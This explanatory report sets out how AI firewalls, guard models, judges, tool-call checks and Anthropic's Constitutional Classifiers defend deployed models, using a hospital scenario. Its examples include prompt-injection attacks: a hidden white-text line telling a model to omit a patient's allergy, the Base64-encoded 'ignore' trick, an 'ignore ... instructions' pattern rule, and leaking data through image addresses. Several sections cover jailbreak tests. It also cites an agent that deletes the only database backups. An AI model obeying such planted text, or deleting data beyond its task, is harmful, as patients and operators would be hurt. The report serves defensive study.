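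According to the draft, ε values up to 1 give strong protection in most cases. Many real systems use values between 1 and 20, but in experiments the higher values haven't always given meaningful protection.

Even a low ε can be misleading if δ is large. Some systems, including Google's, measure the budget with a different number, ρ (rho), which converts to ε as follows:

ε = ρ + 2 × √(ρ × ln(1/δ))

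A ρ of 0.1 gives an ε of about 1.5 if δ is 0.01, but about 4.4 if δ is 10⁻²⁰. Both values of ε describe the same protection, so a vendor could quote the more flattering one. The draft suggests a δ of 10⁻⁵ for most comparisons. At that value, Google's reduction in ρ from 0.641 to 0.215 lowers ε from about 6.1 to 3.4. The improvement is real, but "three times smaller" overstates the change in ε.

The guarantee also depends on correct software. If a programming error left out the noise, the model would still work, probably better than with it, so users would have no reason to suspect a problem. Near and Darais advise using well-tested libraries instead of writing the code from scratch. Even then, the surrounding system can leak information. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (Bell-Clark, Cheu and colleagues, 2026) reports side channels (indirect signals such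 as timing or memory use) in Google's platform for private computation. An insider could have used them to get around the platform's differential privacy.

Differential privacy's guarantee covers only the results that went through the private procedure. If a hospital trains a model with differential privacy but also publishes exact statistics from the same records, the guarantee does not cover those statistics. Nor does it stop a thief from copying the records directly from the hospital's computers.

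## How AI firewalls inspect prompts, outputs and tool calls

An AI firewall filters what passes between a model and its users, data or tools. It is meant to catch hidden instructions, such as a line of white text on a white background, added to a referral letter before it reaches the hospital, instructing the model to leave out the patient's penicillin allergy. Encryption would protect the altered letter on its way to the server, and a confidential VM would process it like any other, because neither checks the text for malicious instructions.

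### Why a network firewall misses the attack

A network firewall mainly checks where a connection comes from, where it goes and which protocol it uses. The hospital's firewall has to let staff reach the model, and the hidden line travels inside that permitted connection. Some firewalls also decrypt traffic and search it for known malicious code, but the hidden line is ordinary English. A doctor writing to a colleague about something else could reasonably make the same request, "don't mention the allergy".

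Conventional software keeps code and data apart, but a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the outside document as one sequence of tokens (Lan and Kaul, 2026, *The Cognitive Firewall*). Text in the document can therefore work as an instruction, which leaves the model open to this attack. The web browser rule that stops one site from reading another site's data offers little protection here because the model is supposed to read the outside text.

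### One letter's route through the filter

A clerk uploads the letter and asks for a summary. The filter first normalises the text, converting it to a plain form that later checks can read. This reverses tricks an attacker might use, such as writing "ignore" as "aWdub3Jl" in Base64, a common encoding, or replacing some letters with identical-looking Cyrillic ones. The filter can also compare what the model would read with what a person would see. Lan and Kaul of eBay built a browser filter that blocks text that is less than 10% opaque, has a font size near zero or sits off the screen. Their prototype does not measure colour contrast, so it would probably miss white text on a white background.

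Pattern rules come next. One rule might block any text that contains "ignore" followed within a few words by "instructions". The rule takes almost no time to run, but it misses rewordings such as "disregard what you were told earlier".

The filter then looks for personal data. Some kinds have a format it can check. A British NHS number, for example, has ten digits, and the last depends on the other nine. For 943 476 5919, the filter multiplies the first nine digits by 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 2, and adds the results to get 299. Dividing by 11 leaves a remainder of 2, and 11 − 2 gives 9, which matches the last digit. Only about one in eleven random ten-digit numbers passes this test, so the check rules out most false matches, such as phone numbers. Names have no such format, and finding them usually takes a trained model. The hospital can't block all personal data, since its records are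 mostly personal data. It could have the filter replace each name with a placeholder and put the name back in the finished summary.

A guard model, trained to classify text as allowed or disallowed, now reads the prompt and the letter. If it finds nothing wrong, the main model writes the summary, and a guard model checks that too. The second check can catch another patient's details or dangerous advice. But a summary that omits an allergy looks harmless by itself, so the guard model would have to compare it with the letter to notice the omission.

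Checking the output also takes time. If the filter waits for the complete reply, the user has to wait too. If it checks the reply in pieces, the user may have read part of it before the filter stops the rest.

Finally, the filter allows the text, edits it (for instance by deleting the hidden line), blocks it or refers it to a person.

Running every check on every request would be expensive, so many filters start with the cheap ones. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) describes how a filter called BARBICAN does this, according to its design documents:

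1. It decodes the text, labels where each part came from and applies pattern rules.
2. It converts the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures how close this is to the average of known attacks of each type.
3. It compares the resulting score with two thresholds, one for review and a higher one for blocking.
4. It sends anything between the two thresholds to a small classifier.

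The classifier can clear a suspicious text only if further conditions also hold. If BARBICAN fails, it blocks traffic. However, the paper found that the system's own records of its operation differ from its design documents.

### How a guard model learns and decides

Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are well-known guard models. To train one, a developer usually starts with a language model that can already read and collects thousands of prompts and replies. People, sometimes helped by other models, label each as safe or unsafe under a written policy. The training program shows the model an example and calculates a penalty from the probability p that the model gave to the correct label:

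penalty = −ln(p)

A model that gives the correct label a probability of 90% gets a penalty of 0.11, while one that gives it 10% gets a penalty of 2.30. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average penalty. Good training data also includes harmless text that resembles an attack, such as a lecture on prompt injection. Otherwise the model may learn to flag certain words regardless of context.

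The finished model produces a raw score for each label, and the difference between the two gives the probability that the text is unsafe:

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^(safe score − unsafe score))

If the letter gets 3.4 for "safe" and 1.2 for "unsafe", the difference is 2.2 and the probability is about 10%. The model's work ends there. Someone still has to choose a threshold above which the filter blocks, and that choice depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Blocking is the cheaper option on average when the probability is higher than

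cost of a wrong block / (cost of a wrong block + cost of a missed attack)

If a missed attack is 19 times as bad as a wrongly blocked letter, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%, and the filter blocks the letter. If a missed attack is four times as bad, the threshold is 20% and the filter lets the letter through.

This calculation assumes that the probabilities are accurate, meaning that one in ten letters with a score of 10% is an attack. They are often inaccurate, because attacks are much more common in training data than in a hospital's post. A hospital would do better to test several thresholds on its own letters and count the false alarms.

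BARBICAN derives both of its thresholds from the scores of recent traffic, so it adapts to a hospital whose letters all look slightly unusual. But if the filter blocked the highest-scoring 1% of recent texts, it would block one text in a hundred even in a week without attacks, and an attacker could raise the threshold by sending a flood of crude attacks, allowing a subtler one to pass.

### Rules, guard models and judges

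A developer can use a general language model as a judge in place of a guard model. The developer writes the policy into the judge's prompt and asks it whether a text complies.

| | Fixed rules | Guard model | General model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for the decision | Patterns that someone wrote | Labelled examples | A written policy |
| Changing the policy | Edit a rule | Often requires new examples and retraining | Edit the prompt |
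| Cost per check | Almost nothing | One run of a fairly small model | One or more runs of a larger model, often with written reasoning |
| Typical failure | The attacker rewords the text | The attack is unlike the training examples | The judge misreads the policy or obeys the text it is judging |

*Cognitive Firewall* (2026), which is unrelated to Lan and Kaul's system despite the name, tests a judge of this kind. The judge, Qwen3, is an open model with eight billion weights that checks each turn of a conversation at up to four points. This takes three or four calls to the judge, with a budget of about 400 tokens each, or fewer if an early check blocks the request. For a 100-token patient summary, a judge that used its full budget could process up to 16 times as many tokens as the summary contains. The advantage is that the policy is easy to change. The hospital could add "summaries must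 not leave out allergies" and have the rule in force within hours.

Judges and guard models have to read the attacker's text, so the attacker can include instructions or false claims meant to mislead them too. A hidden line might claim that the hospital's security team has already approved the letter. Such a claim has no effect on a fixed rule, which is one reason to keep rules even though they are easy to evade.

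### Where to put the filter

A gateway is a server that all of an organisation's AI traffic passes through. It lets the hospital apply one policy to every application and model it uses. But the gateway may receive the clerk's request and the letter as one block of text, with nothing to show which part came from outside. It is also one more machine with readable patient records, unless it runs in a TEE.

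A filter inside the application has more context, including the letter's outside origin and which patient's record the clerk has open. It can also catch some attacks that a filter further along would miss, such as hidden text on a web page, which looks like any other text once a program has extracted it. But every development team has to add and maintain the filter, and any application that a team overlooks is unprotected.

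The model's provider can filter for all its customers at once and may notice the same attack in many places, but it doesn't know the hospital's own rules, such as which staff may see psychiatric notes. Checks can run in several of these positions at once. *ElephantBroker* (Lupascu and Lupascu, 2026) describes an agent system with checks in the agent software, in a gateway and in the code library that calls the model. The system also scans text before saving it to the agent's long-term memory, since an instruction stored there as a "fact" could influence the agent weeks later.

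Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compares the filters of four large providers, based mainly on their documentation from May 2026:

| Provider | Form of the filter | What the customer controls |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | A paid layer called Guardrails that runs alongside the model | Harm categories and thresholds |
| Anthropic | Enforcement of its usage policy on its own servers | Mainly how the application responds when it receives a notice of refusal |
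| OpenAI | A free moderation service, plus checks in its toolkit for building agents | Whether to call the service, and whether before or after the model |
| Google | Filters built into its Vertex AI service | One of five threshold settings for each of four harm categories |

The main difference between the providers is who is responsible for moderation. OpenAI's moderation service only works if the customer calls it. Anthropic's enforcement requires no action from the customer, but Ansari calls it opaque, and a hospital can't tune it without seeing how it works. Google combines the two approaches by letting customers adjust the filters for hate speech, harassment, dangerous content and sexually explicit content, but not those for child sexual abuse material and personal data.

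A hospital would probably want to relax some of these settings, because records from a sexual health clinic could trigger the filter for explicit content. None of Google's four adjustable categories covers an instruction to omit an allergy. Filters for harmful content and filters for prompt injection detect different things, so a buyer should ask about each.

Ansari rates output filtering as deployable today against ordinary users, but adequate in only two of twelve combinations of attacker skill and role. It does worst against people who can retrain the model, because retraining can remove the model's own refusals. A filter outside the model still works after retraining, but an operator can switch it off. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, although a second rater checked seven of the paper's twenty mechanisms and agreed on five.

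### Checks on each tool call

Hidden instructions are more dangerous when the model is an agent, because an agent can act on them. Suppose the hospital's model can also look up records and send emails. It does this by writing a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments, such as a recipient and a message. An ordinary program then carries out the request, so a good time to check it is just before the program runs it.

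The simplest check compares the tool call with a schema, which describes the arguments each tool accepts. All four providers Ansari covers offer some form of this check. If the tool sends email, the check can confirm that the recipient is a valid email address, but not that it is the right one.

Lan and Kaul's system goes further by checking each request before the browser sends it. A small program checks that the destination is on a list of trusted sites and that the type of request fits the user's goal. If the user asked for a summary, the agent may fetch data but not post or delete anything. These rules don't involve a language model, so they still apply after an injected instruction has fooled the agent. However, they have to cover every way data can leave the browser. An attacker can get an agent to display an image whose web address contains a patient's details, and loading the image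 sends those details to the attacker's server.

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. An agent that summarises letters needs to read only one patient's record at a time. If it has no email tool, a hidden instruction can't make it send an email. An agent that runs code should do so in a sandbox, an environment from which it can't reach other systems. Of the four providers, only OpenAI offered a ready-made sandbox that Ansari considered a full product. The others mostly left customers to build their own.

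Permissions don't prevent an agent from misusing access it legitimately has. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to free up disk space. It finds a folder called "active" in the backups, takes this to mean backups in progress and deletes the only copies from which the database could be restored. The command is valid and the agent is allowed to delete files, so a permission check lets the deletion through.

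Many systems hold risky actions until a person approves them, because a person might notice what automated checks miss. But He and Yu warn that people who review dozens of harmless requests an hour start to approve them carelessly. At 60 requests an hour, a reviewer has one minute to work out what the agent is trying to do and decide whether to allow it. It makes sense to reserve approval for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting records or sending data outside the organization.

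He and Yu propose a panel of models instead. Each has a role, such as security auditor or database administrator, and some can veto an action. A separate program carries out the action only after verifying enough signed votes. In tests based on 500 invented scenarios, the panel approved 0.3% of unsafe actions, compared with 18.5% for a single model. It typically added a delay of 1.5 to 4 seconds. The results exclude ambiguous scenarios, where a second opinion probably matters most.

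The benefit of a panel depends on its members making different mistakes. If three models each wrongly approve 18.5% of unsafe actions and their errors are independent, all three will approve about 0.6% of unsafe actions. If they make the same mistakes, all three will approve 18.5%, and the hospital gains nothing by paying for the second and third models. He and Yu therefore require models from different families.

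### Limiting what untrusted text can influence

Another approach assumes that any outside text may be malicious and limits what that text can affect, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of this research, describes two such systems. CaMeL separates the agent's sequence of steps from the data it handles, and Fides labels data for trust and secrecy and enforces those labels while the agent runs.

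Suppose the clerk asks the agent to summarise the letter and send the summary to the patient's GP. In a design like CaMeL, a planning model sees only the clerk's request and writes a plan:

1. Read the letter and store it as L.
2. Have a second model, which has no tools, summarise L, and store the result as S.
3. Look up the GP's address in the hospital's own register and store it as G.
4. Send S to G.

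The system labels L as untrusted because it came from outside, and S as untrusted because anything computed from untrusted data inherits the label. G is trusted. The hospital allows untrusted text in a message but requires a trusted recipient. If the letter contains a hidden order to send the summary to another address, that order can affect the wording of S but cannot change G or add a fifth step. Secrecy labels work in the opposite direction and could, for example, keep a patient's record out of a web search.

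Tracking influence protects the agent's actions but not the accuracy of what it writes. The hidden line about the allergy would still work, because it only has to change the summary.

The planner must never read the letter, because the letter could then influence everything the planner decided afterwards. The system would have to label all those decisions untrusted and block almost every useful action, a problem that *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) calls over-tainting. The system avoids this by storing the letter as L, which the planner can pass on without opening. But the survey notes that such methods add substantial running time, which limits their use in agents that have to respond quickly.

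Influence is also hard to trace once a model has read the text. The model can paraphrase an instruction, let it affect a decision without repeating any of its words, or store it in memory and act on it in a later session (Cai and Wen, 2026, *Ghost in the Agent*). Cai and Wen's tool, NeuroTaint, is designed to detect all three. In a test of 400 scenarios that they designed themselves, it was better than Fides at linking untrusted sources to the actions they influenced. However, NeuroTaint examines an agent's records afterwards, so it can help explain an incident but can't prevent it.

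### Why a permission check is firmer than a classifier

A classifier assesses each text separately, so an attacker can keep rewording an attack to try to get it through. If a guard model misses 1% of attacks and an attacker tries 100 versions, each with an independent 1% chance of getting through, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Rewording doesn't help against a check that allows emails only to registered GPs, because the check depends on the recipient and not on the text.

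This guarantee holds only if the list of GPs is correct, the check covers every route the agent can use to send data, and an attacker cannot change the rules. It also covers only what the rule checks, so an email to the right GP is still permitted even if it contains a dangerous mistake.

These restrictions make the agent less useful. A patient who has just moved may have a GP who isn't on the list yet, and the agent can't send the summary until someone adds the new address. A request such as "book the tests this letter asks for" is even harder to handle, because the agent's actions are supposed to depend on the letter. The hospital could let the agent book tests from a short list of routine blood tests when a letter requests them, and require approval for anything else. That keeps the damage from a malicious letter small, but the agent does less by itself. Classifiers are more useful for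 open-ended text, where nobody can list in advance everything that should be allowed.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. The company's first statement, Binance's *Security Incident Update*, mentioned an engineer's compromised laptop but no AI. A fuller account followed on 3 November. According to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), it describes these steps:

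1. In June an engineer who wanted to install an AI coding tool downloaded a tampered installer. Binance replaced the computer, but the attackers had learned about the engineer's role and colleagues.
2. In September the attackers posed as recruiters and got another engineer to download a coding test that contained malware.
3. On 20 October they used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more engineers' devices. One of these held a permission to deploy software.
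4. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to deploy a program that started the theft.

According to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026), Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques and has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. Mynavi News' *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (2026) points out that Binance hasn't said which function of the tool the attackers abused. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* refers to a flaw in the tool, but the Binance statements it quotes don't mention one.

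The security executive Ori Segal thinks the AI tool was the only new element. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal calls the rest classic techniques, including a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, and says that "none of it required a model". Segal's company sells a product that detects suspicious activity in video calls, so it has an interest in drawing attention to fake interviews, but the published steps of the attack support Segal's view. ITPro also quotes a security architect who was astonished that a few compromised laptops could lead to such a large theft and blamed a failure to separate systems.

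Without knowing how the attackers used the tool, nobody outside Binance can say whether an AI firewall would have stopped them. A guard model might have caught instructions hidden in text that the tool read, but it would have had little to detect if the attackers logged in as the engineer and made requests that looked routine. Tighter permissions could have helped in either case, because attackers can't use an AI tool to take over other engineers' computers if the tool can't reach them.

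## How well AI firewalls detect attacks

Because attacks are rare, an AI firewall can catch nearly all of them and still raise mostly false alarms. Software that looks for rare training runs has the same problem. Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are malicious. A filter with a recall of 95% catches 950 of them. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless requests, so only 8.7% of its 10,940 alarms are real.

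If p is the share of requests that are malicious, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

share of alarms that are real = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Lowering the false positive rate changes the result dramatically:

| False positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |
| 0.01% | 950 | 100 | 90.5% |

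Raising recall barely increases the share of alarms that are correct. Attacks would account for only 9.1% of alarms from a filter that caught every attack but still had a 1% false positive rate.

If a hospital receives 500 letters a day and one malicious letter a year, a firewall with a 1% false positive rate will raise about five false alarms a day, or about 1,800 for every malicious letter. Staff could cope with five a day, but they would probably stop reading the warnings long before the malicious letter arrived.

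Very low false positive rates are also hard to measure. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) tested NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's open-source filtering toolkit, in front of a model that reads security logs. Attackers can get text into such logs, for example through a failed login. The model recognised 25.0% of 200 attacks without the toolkit and 94.5% with it. The filter wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless log lines, a false positive rate of 0.1%, but one error in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. If 0.1% of log lines were malicious, about half of the alarms would be real at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but only about one in seven at 0.6%.

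Koutidis and colleagues made the attacks themselves, mostly by pasting harmful requests from public collections into log lines. A bomb-making question in a server log may be easier to detect than an instruction written for the system under attack.

### Missed attacks and wrong refusals

In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) measured how the blocking threshold affects how often harmful prompts get through and how often harmless ones are blocked. Jev is a model that returns a probability for whatever judgement a developer specifies, such as whether a prompt is harmful. They put it in front of a small open model and sent 720 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous.

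| Set-up | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| Block prompts that score 50% or more | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Block prompts that score 90% or more; check the replies to those between 30% and 90% | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Block prompts that score 76.5% or more | 4.6% | 4.0% |

The simple filter with a threshold of 76.5% did better than the more complicated one, which also checks replies. After further tuning, the version with reply checks got down to 3.9% at the same refusal rate, but it showed no clear advantage in a test on separate prompts. Cognetti and Krishnamachari had chosen thresholds to refuse at most 10% of harmless prompts, but in that test the thresholds refused 14%. A vendor that tunes and tests a filter on the same prompts will tend to report better figures than its customers get.

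One of the wrongly blocked prompts was "What is suicide?" The test used only harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so the refusal rate in ordinary use should be lower. A hospital's refusal rate may be closer to the test result than most customers' rates, because suicide comes up every day in psychiatric records.

The choice of harmful prompts matters just as much. With the 50% threshold, the model answered 0.4% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench, a public collection, and 7.5% of those in XSTest, another public collection. Testing only on AdvBench would have made the filter look almost perfect. Some answers to harmful prompts were safe, including six of the 40 that one of the researchers read.

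Comparisons between products vary in the same way. *Cognitive Firewall* compares its own judge with three published guard models, all protecting the same target model. The table shows the share of attacks that got at least one harmful reply, and the share of harmless prompts refused:

| Filter | Direct requests (100) | Requests split over several turns (50) | Conversations written by human attackers (50) | Harmless prompts refused (120) |
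|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 30% | 74% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1% | 36% | 38% | 3% |
| ShieldGemma | 26% | 22% | 44% | 18% |
| Granite Guardian | 0% | 20% | 26% | 21% |
| Cognitive Firewall | 1% | 2% | 14% | 8% |

Llama Guard 3 stopped almost all direct requests, but more than a third of the longer attacks succeeded, perhaps because it classifies each message separately. Requests split over several turns succeeded more often with the filter than without it, but this is probably chance, since the difference is three conversations and the target model's replies vary from run to run.

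Cognitive Firewall's lead is also uncertain. Its developers looked at some of the test conversations while writing the judge's prompts, and they did not tune the rival filters. Tuning probably doesn't explain the whole lead, because on fresh conversations the firewall still let through only 4% of the split requests and 14% of the human-written attacks. But its advantage over Granite Guardian on the human-written attacks is only six conversations, which is not statistically significant. The model that decided which replies were harmful is also from the same family as the judge, so the two may make the same mistakes.

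### The delay

NeMo Guardrails needs three model calls for every request it lets through, to check the request, answer it and check the answer. In Koutidis and colleagues' test on a single Apple computer, the median time rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. This 46-fold increase overstates the delay from filtering, because the 0.31 seconds covers only a short classification and the 14.14 seconds includes a full answer. A data centre would also be faster. The number of model calls is a more useful figure for planning.

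Koutidis and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the work. First, they had a small model read each request and pass on only the suspicious ones. This cut the average number of calls to 1.15 and the median time to 0.18 seconds, but recall fell to 58.0%. They also tried putting simple pattern rules in front of the filter. Recall rose slightly, to 95.0%, with no extra false alarms, but the typical delay hardly changed because harmless requests match no rule and still go through all three calls. The rules reverse the same four disguises that the researchers had used to build part of the test, so good results on that part are to be expected.

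The hospital could accept 14 seconds for a letter that nobody will read until the afternoon, but it would need something faster for a live conversation.

### What an outside test tells a buyer

Cognetti and Krishnamachari don't work for Jev's maker, and Koutidis and colleagues don't work for Nvidia, so they had less reason than a vendor to choose prompts that made the product look good. Tests like theirs can reveal a weak product and compare products on the same prompts. The developers of Cognitive Firewall are less independent because they compared other people's filters with their own.

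Even an independent test result may not apply to a different set-up. The NeMo figures depend on the 14-billion-weight model that did the checking, which a buyer might replace with a cheaper one. Cognetti and Krishnamachari used a version of Jev labelled "latest", and later versions may behave differently.

The tests also used prompts fixed in advance, and attackers who adapt to a filter succeed far more often. *Cognitive Firewall* cites research in which human attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that had single-digit attack success rates in automated tests.

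A buyer can at least measure false alarms on its own data. If the hospital ran 3,000 harmless letters through a filter with no alarms, it could be about 95% confident that the false positive rate for such letters was below 0.1%. Collecting them would take six days at 500 letters a day. Recall is harder to measure because the hospital has few real attacks to test with.

### How Anthropic trains its classifiers

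Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of its filters, called Constitutional Classifiers. The filters block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they wouldn't catch a hidden line about a patient's allergy. But the tests show how effective filters can be when a well-funded developer gives them a narrow target.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what to allow and what to block. For example, it allows explanations of household chemicals and blocks advice on purifying restricted ones. They turn the list into training data in four steps:

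1. A model without training to refuse writes prompts and replies for every category, both harmful and harmless.
2. Other programs translate and reword these examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A model invents further attacks.
4. The researchers add harmless prompts from contractors.

They then train one classifier for prompts and another for replies. To cover a new threat, they can edit the list and generate new examples instead of waiting for people to label thousands of texts.

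After each token the model writes, the classifier for replies estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the reply stops. Training starts by scoring the estimate at each token separately, then gradually shifts to scoring the highest estimate so far, because in real use a single estimate above the threshold ends the reply.

The software around the classifier has to work too. In one test, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged a reply, so for a while it looked as if a tester had beaten the classifier itself.

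### Results from 2025

Sharma and colleagues first built a strict prototype and offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten questions, but nobody found a universal jailbreak. However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which made it useless as a product.

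A later version, trained only on chemical weapons, was far more practical. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the success rate of 10,000 automatically generated jailbreaks fell from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 19, or 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same improvements to the prototype's broader list of weapons, the false positive rate was about 1.74%, so the low refusal figure applies to the narrower filter.

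In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a filter for chemical-weapons questions. Over a week, 339 people made more than 300,000 attempts. For the first five days nobody got past the filter on all eight questions. Four people then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The software developer Simon Willison had criticised Anthropic's focus on universal jailbreaks, since a method that works for only some of the questions also reveals a worrying gap. The focus makes sense for a weapon that takes many steps to build, because an attacker with a 60% chance of getting a full answer at each of ten steps has a 0.6% chance of getting all ten. It makes much less sense for patient records, where one success is a breach.

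### A cheaper version in 2026

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) redesigned the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The original reply classifier checked replies without the prompt, but some harmful replies look harmless on their own. The new classifier checks both together. This made the filter stronger but increased its compute use by 50%, so the researchers looked for ways to reduce it.

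They first put a smaller classifier in front of the main one. It used about a third as much compute per exchange and passed about 10% of traffic on to the main classifier. Together, the two stages used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the main classifier on every exchange, and the small classifier accounted for most of that.

Cunningham and colleagues then replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which takes numbers the protected model has already calculated while generating its reply, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results. For a model with 27 billion weights, they estimate that this takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with four billion weights. The probe adds almost no computation and passes on 5.5% of traffic, so the total computation falls to about 0.055, an eighth of the previous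 figure. Averaging the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens keeps a single odd word from triggering it.

| System | Computing cost (oldest system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts by testers | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then the main one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
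| Probe, then the main classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The newest system would add less than 1% to the model's running cost if the oldest added about as much as the 2025 version did. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the figure at close to 5% of the cost of running some models, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.’s Direst Risks* (2026). He may have been referring to earlier classifiers.

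The clearest improvement is the reduction in compute. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the 2025 figure was an increase in refusals, measured on a different sample. In their own comparison, the oldest design had a refusal rate of 0.073%, and both intermediate systems had lower rates than the final one.

Even at a refusal rate of 0.05%, or 500 refusals per million requests, most refusals can be false alarms. If ten of those million requests were real attempts to get help with such weapons, at most 2% of the refusals would be correct.

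The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weak. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions. They would have found one or two in the same number of attempts if the rate had been the same as for the system with the small classifier. No tester in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the system with the small classifier either, but outside experts later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

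A probe also needs access to the model's internal calculations. A hospital that uses a model through someone else's interface can't add one itself.

### Making attacks slower and easier to notice

In response to the successful attacks, Anthropic argues that a breakable filter can still be useful because it slows attackers down and gives staff time to react. The public demo gave attackers two advantages they wouldn't normally have. An automatic grader told them immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, and update the classifiers when it found a weakness.

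Watching for repeat attempts also helps with false alarms. If 1% of a harmless user's requests set off the filter at random, the chance of five or more alarms in 20 requests would be about one in 700,000. In practice, false alarms aren't random, and a toxicologist might set off the filter every day. Repeated alarms are therefore a good reason to look at an account, but not to close it automatically.

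Speed matters because other people can reuse a jailbreak until the developer fixes the weakness. The one serious weakness in Anthropic's newest system took 30 hours to find, which is long enough to discourage a curious user but not a determined group.

### Anthropic's release pause

Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company is waiting until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard. Anthropic announced a separate six-week delay in training its next model at the same time.

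The decision doesn't contradict the published results, which cover a few kinds of weapons and earlier models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also mentions cyberattacks as misuse that safeguards have to prevent. Requests for help with cyberattacks may be harder to filter, because a company testing its own defences asks many of the same questions as a criminal.

A filter that was good enough for one model may also be too weak for a more capable one, even if its recall stays the same. If each missed attack becomes ten times as harmful, the filter has to miss a tenth as many to keep the expected harm constant, so a recall of 95% would have to rise to 99.5%. The developer could try to achieve this by lowering the blocking threshold, but the filter would then refuse more harmless requests.

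## Evidence that outsiders can check

A developer can measure how often its own filters fail. The hospital can't look inside the service it rents, so it depends on evidence from others, such as a certificate, an auditor's report, a public list of software versions or a mathematical proof. These differ in what they prove, who can check them and whom the hospital still has to trust.

### Certificates and audits

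A product certificate, such as the FIPS 140-3 certificate of a hardware security module, means that a laboratory tested one version of the product against a standard. The FIPS certificate is good evidence that the module protects keys, but not that the developer keeps its keys there. Certification is also slow. The UK government cites a 2021 survey in which security certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, took six months to a year on average, and many firms didn't seek it because of the cost. A product with monthly updates would change six to twelve times in that period.

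An organisational audit examines a company's controls, such as limits on who may open customer data and managers' reviews of those permissions. Many cloud companies commission one called SOC 2. The auditor checks samples of the company's records, so a good result is evidence that staff followed the rules during the audit period.

A management-system certificate covers how a company runs itself. The standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which addresses, for example, who is responsible for risks and how often the company reviews them. A company can meet this standard and still have a weak model. UKAS has been developing accreditation for the organisations that issue these certificates.

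A newer European standard, EN 304 223, covers AI security itself, including prompt injection and tampering with training data. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the method for assessing whether a company meets it was still being developed when the standard came out in December 2025.

These certificates all describe a product or a company at some earlier time. They would still be valid if the cloud company had moved the hospital to a smaller model this morning, or if an engineer had switched off the AI firewall to fix a fault.

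### The UK's plans for assurance providers

In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government considered three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance: certifying the people who do it, certifying their methods, or accrediting their firms. It chose to start with people because it thought the market was too immature for the other two. Certifying a method could also suggest a consensus that doesn't exist yet and make the method harder to update. The plan may one day let the hospital hire a certified auditor, but it doesn't cover certification of AI products, including models.

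The roadmap cites a report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm, which gives the plan a real problem to solve.

A consortium began the work in June 2026. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists the consortium's tasks for an initial one-year term: a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information that assurance providers need from their clients. In *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, techUK expects auditors to be the first to get a professional certificate.

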